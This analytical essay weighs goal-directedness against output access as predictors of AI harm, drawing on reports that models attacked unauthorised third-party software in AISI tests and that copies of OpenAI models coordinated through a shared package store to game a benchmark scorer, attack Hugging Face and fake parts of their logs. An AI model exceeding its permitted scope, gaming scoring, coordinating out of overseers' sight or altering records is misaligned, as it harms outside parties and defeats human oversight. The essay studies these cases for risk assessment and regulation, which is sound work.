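Chiappetta and Mahari give a legal reason for measuring something close to goal-directedness. A system may cause harm through a long chain of actions that no person specified or expected. The developer may then lack the state of mind that the law requires for fault, the user may be too far removed from the decisions, and the system can't bear legal duties. Chiappetta and Mahari worry that no one will be responsible. Victims would then find it harder to get redress, which would be a reason to watch such systems closely even if they caused no more incidents than others.

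The main practical objection is cost. Testing one recommender can take weeks of retraining, whereas an inspector can recheck permissions after every update.

Many harmful systems also have no goal for a test to find. If someone points the nightly deletion script at the wrong folder, it will destroy a company's accounts, even though it doesn't tend to seek out files or resist being stopped. A program that misreads a decimal point in a prescription could kill a patient. Both would correctly count as tools, so a regulator who assumed tools were safe would overlook them.

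A high goal-directedness score can even indicate lower risk, depending on the target. A coding assistant that worked hard to stay within its user's permission would score highly for that target, and would be safer for it. Testers therefore need to specify the goal before they can treat a higher score as a sign of higher risk. They don't need a similar qualification when judging risk by the output channel, since removing a permission rarely makes a system more dangerous.

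### Three models with the same access

If the output channel determined risk by itself, different models with the same access would behave about equally badly. AISI tested something close to this in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which gave three OpenAI models difficult security puzzles. Each puzzle named the computers the model was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to be switched on by accident, and in the main scenarios the model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other language models simulated the computers, the internet and the people on it. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

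The test checked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target depends on. Here the software belonged to outsiders, and nobody had authorised the models to touch it. The most severe stage was trying to get harmful code into an outsider's project. GPT-6 Astra reached this stage in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which ran on a smaller set of scenarios, never reached it. Souly and colleagues report the same results, rounded.

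All three models had the same kind of simulated access, so the output channel cannot explain the nearly fivefold difference. Goal-directedness is one possible explanation, but Souly and colleagues did not measure it. With only three models, a score unrelated to the attacks would still rank them in the right order one time in six.

A difference in ability could also explain the result. Many runs ended while the model was still stuck on an earlier step, such as setting up an account, so a less able model could have tried just as hard and made less progress. The gap in ability between these two models is large. Help Net Security reports that on AISI's simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A fairer measure of disposition would count the runs in which each model began an attack, whether or not the attack made any progress.

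The models may also have differed in whether they took the situation to be real. Astra often discussed this in its reasoning, apparently more than the older models did, and sometimes gave being in a simulation as its reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may account for some of its attacks, but they doubt it explains everything, because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. It once dismissed a string as fake for being 63 characters long, when the string had the correct 64.

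The choice of scenarios matters less. Souly and colleagues designed all 100 to draw out this kind of behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. Ten were the scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing, which could have made it look worse than the other systems. But Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs on those ten, so even if the overall figure includes them, its rate on the other 90 would be about 27%.

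On the same ten scenarios, adding one sentence to the instructions had a larger effect than changing the model. When the instructions included a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, with the model, its access and the puzzle unchanged. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on how Astra interpreted its permission. The four remaining attacks are harder to excuse because they broke an explicit rule.

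Astra also asked for permission, which the two older models never did. In the ten scenarios, it asked about a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Astra belongs in the unattended grade because no person was there to refuse, but an inspector who saw only that it asks before acting might put it in the grade for actions that need approval.

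AISI could test for goal-directedness in this experiment by checking whether the attacks depend on what they achieve. It could give the model the puzzle's answer in some runs, and in others use outside software that has no connection to the target. A model that attacks in order to solve the puzzle should leave the software alone in both cases, while one with a habit of attacking whatever it can reach would still attack it.

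OpenAI's own tests rank Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. OpenAI also says in Astra's system card that the model is better at staying within its authorised scope. The results can all be right, because AISI's puzzles often left a model with no legitimate way to finish, and office tasks seldom do. If so, any single risk ranking of the two models would be wrong in one of the settings.

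An earlier incident gives some evidence from outside a simulation. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs, with real internet access that it had switched on deliberately. Scientific American reports that 19 actions in 10 of the runs went beyond the intended scope, some of them directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, so the other five models took none. The models may not have had equal numbers of runs, so these counts can't be compared as rates. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to OpenAI, AISI said its own instructions may have contributed, because they didn't explain how the models could and could not use the internet.

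None of the 19 actions could have reached a real person without internet access, but the models that had access still behaved very differently from one another. Both facts fit the pattern in the invented table, where access makes incidents possible and some property of the system affects how often they happen. Neither fact shows that this property is goal-directedness.

### The attack on Hugging Face

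Another incident that July did far more damage and provides better evidence of what the systems were pursuing. OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which a model has to use a known flaw in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Over several days, hundreds of copies of OpenAI's models went beyond the limits of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the models had done. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

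OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of copies, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Those copies began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 eventually used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

The copies were trying to get a passing score. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They kept going on the assumption that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any copy that had obtained the flag improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the flags the copies already had would have been enough to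 pass.

The copies kept working after they had the flag, so by Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention, the flag was only a means. Their behaviour makes sense as an attempt to get the score under the rules they believed applied. The example also shows that a mistaken belief about scoring can turn a goal the system could have achieved in an afternoon into a much more harmful project.

A rival explanation is that many copies went along with what they found. They arrived at a board full of plans for cheating, and language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them. One copy took charge and sent hundreds of assignments to others, and of 30 copies that METR sampled, nine had received work that originated with it. Some copies risked failing their own task by joining experiments to gather information for the group. This makes sense for a copy pursuing only its own score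 if it already expected to be disqualified, as some did. The goal is easier to see in the group than in each member, so a tester who treated one copy, alone in its sandbox, as the whole system could have missed the coordinated behaviour.

The copies coordinated using access that looked harmless, the permission to install software packages from a shared store inside OpenAI. The store was not built to keep its users' activity separate, so the copies could leave messages for one another there, even though on paper their permissions only let them fetch software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR says that some of their results were beyond what any copy could have managed alone. This board could not have existed if the store had kept users apart. METR did not investigate the copies' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so its report cannot establish how much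 of the harm depended on other kinds of access.

Neither rule would have given much warning of the attack. An inspector sorting by output channel would have read that the copies were isolated and rated them low-risk. A tester sorting by goal-directedness might well have found that the models pursue test scores, as coding models often do, but would have been very unlikely to predict an attack on an outside company. The impossible tasks were probably a better warning sign than either classification. Most of the copies OpenAI launched never used the board, and the first to look for a way to cheat usually had a task they couldn't complete honestly.

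A single incident also can't establish a rate. METR's data cover only the copies that used the board, so we can't compare those that joined with those that could have joined but didn't. The investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves and relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, a copy had faked part of the record, for instance by making it look as if it had run a different command. The faking was small in scale, but it shows that any test of goal-directedness may be unreliable if it depends on logs that the system can alter.

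### The missing data

To fill in the table of 200 deployments with real cases, someone would have to score systems for goal-directedness and then record what harm they did. The researchers who proposed the main measures of goal-directedness have not taken the second step. MacDermott et al. and Everitt et al. tested their measures only in simple simulations. Chiappetta and Mahari want oversight to increase with a system's score, which assumes that scores track risk, as the table would test, but they leave studies linking scores to outcomes for future work.

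Research on governing AI agents is mostly conceptual too. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles and labelled only one of them empirical, a study of practitioners' views. They classed *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Chan and colleagues, as a conceptual paper with a technical proposal. Kolt cites the same paper among his sources on the risks of AI agents, which he says range from automated fraud to changes in work and social norms as people delegate more to AI. Such work gives reasons to expect harm from agents but doesn't measure how much more often they cause it than tools do. The review excluded papers without peer review and searched for work on governance, so it could have missed a technical study of scores and incidents.

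*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the best survey of real products, documents 30 prominent AI agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It would not fill the gap, because it leaves out the ordinary tools needed for comparison. The AI Agent Index website gives each type of product a range of autonomy levels, from 1 to 3 for chat products and 4 to 5 for those that operate a web browser. These levels reflect how much people intervene, so they are closer to an output channel than to a goal-directedness score. Business products sit at levels 1 to 2 while a company is designing them and 3 to 5 once they are in use, so an inspector who graded one during design would have to grade it again after launch.

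The Index also shows that developers disclose little about safety testing, so researchers are unlikely to find out how often these products go wrong. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the 30 products have the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those 13 have a published safety evaluation of the product itself. The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries they tried to fill in, mostly about safety and how products interact with other systems. According to the AI Agent Index's notes on method, companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had replied by publication.

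Rare incidents make the problem harder. In the invented table, 50 acting agents and 50 acting tools were enough because the rates were so far apart. If the true rates were 2% for agents and 1% for tools, a study would need about 2,300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running a causal test on 4,600 products isn't feasible for now.

Researchers could start more easily with simulations like AISI's. They could measure the goal-directedness of 20 or 30 models on harmless tasks, measure their abilities separately, and then give them all the same simulated puzzles with the same access. If the more goal-directed models attacked outsiders more often than equally able but less goal-directed ones, the verdict would have passed a first test. The models might still recognise the simulation, and the result would apply to only one kind of harm,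 but it would provide direct evidence on a question that people now answer mainly by argument.

### Where laws and policies draw the line

Lawmakers have had to choose categories without this evidence, and some avoid the distinction between tools and agents. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, the European Union's AI Act aims to classify a system's overall level of risk and require proportionate safeguards. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, takes a similar approach. Goal-directedness and the output channel can then both count as evidence of risk without either one defining a legal category. But someone still has to judge how much weight each deserves, without the data that would answer that question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think these approaches need to engage more with what is new about AI agents.

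Rules for self-driving cars use levels of autonomy instead, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for their profiles. They argue that applying one standard to all AI agents risks overregulating some and underregulating others. Autonomy levels are easy to explain and fairly easy to check, but they have the same weakness as the output channel. A recommender that only ranks videos would get a low level no matter how it influenced its viewers.

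Singapore went further in January 2026 and released a framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework of this kind, and they note that neither the European Union nor the United States had one. The framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It says, in the passage Raji and Bashir quote, that agents usually have "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps towards a goal the user has set. Its examples of actions are searching the web and creating files.

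This definition combines the two schemes, since it mentions both goals and actions. In the invented table, it would cover roughly the 50 agents that act directly, the group with the highest incident rate. It would exclude the deletion script, which does no planning, and probably a chatbot that tries to make a sale within a single reply. A regulator who wants to concentrate on that group could reasonably accept those omissions if other rules cover faulty scripts and manipulative sales talk.

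The definition's reference to a goal set by the user is a more serious limitation. A company, not its viewers, decides that its recommender should maximise retention. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set the models a series of security tasks, and the copies pursued a passing score by means that nobody had asked for. Read strictly, the definition covers the assigned goal but leaves out the pursuit of a passing score, which explains the attack. Under the framework, agents only "usually" have these features, so a regulator need not read it so strictly. A clearer definition would cover any outcome that the system's behaviour promotes, whoever chose it, but enforcing it would require tests of goal-directedness that regulators cannot yet run at scale.
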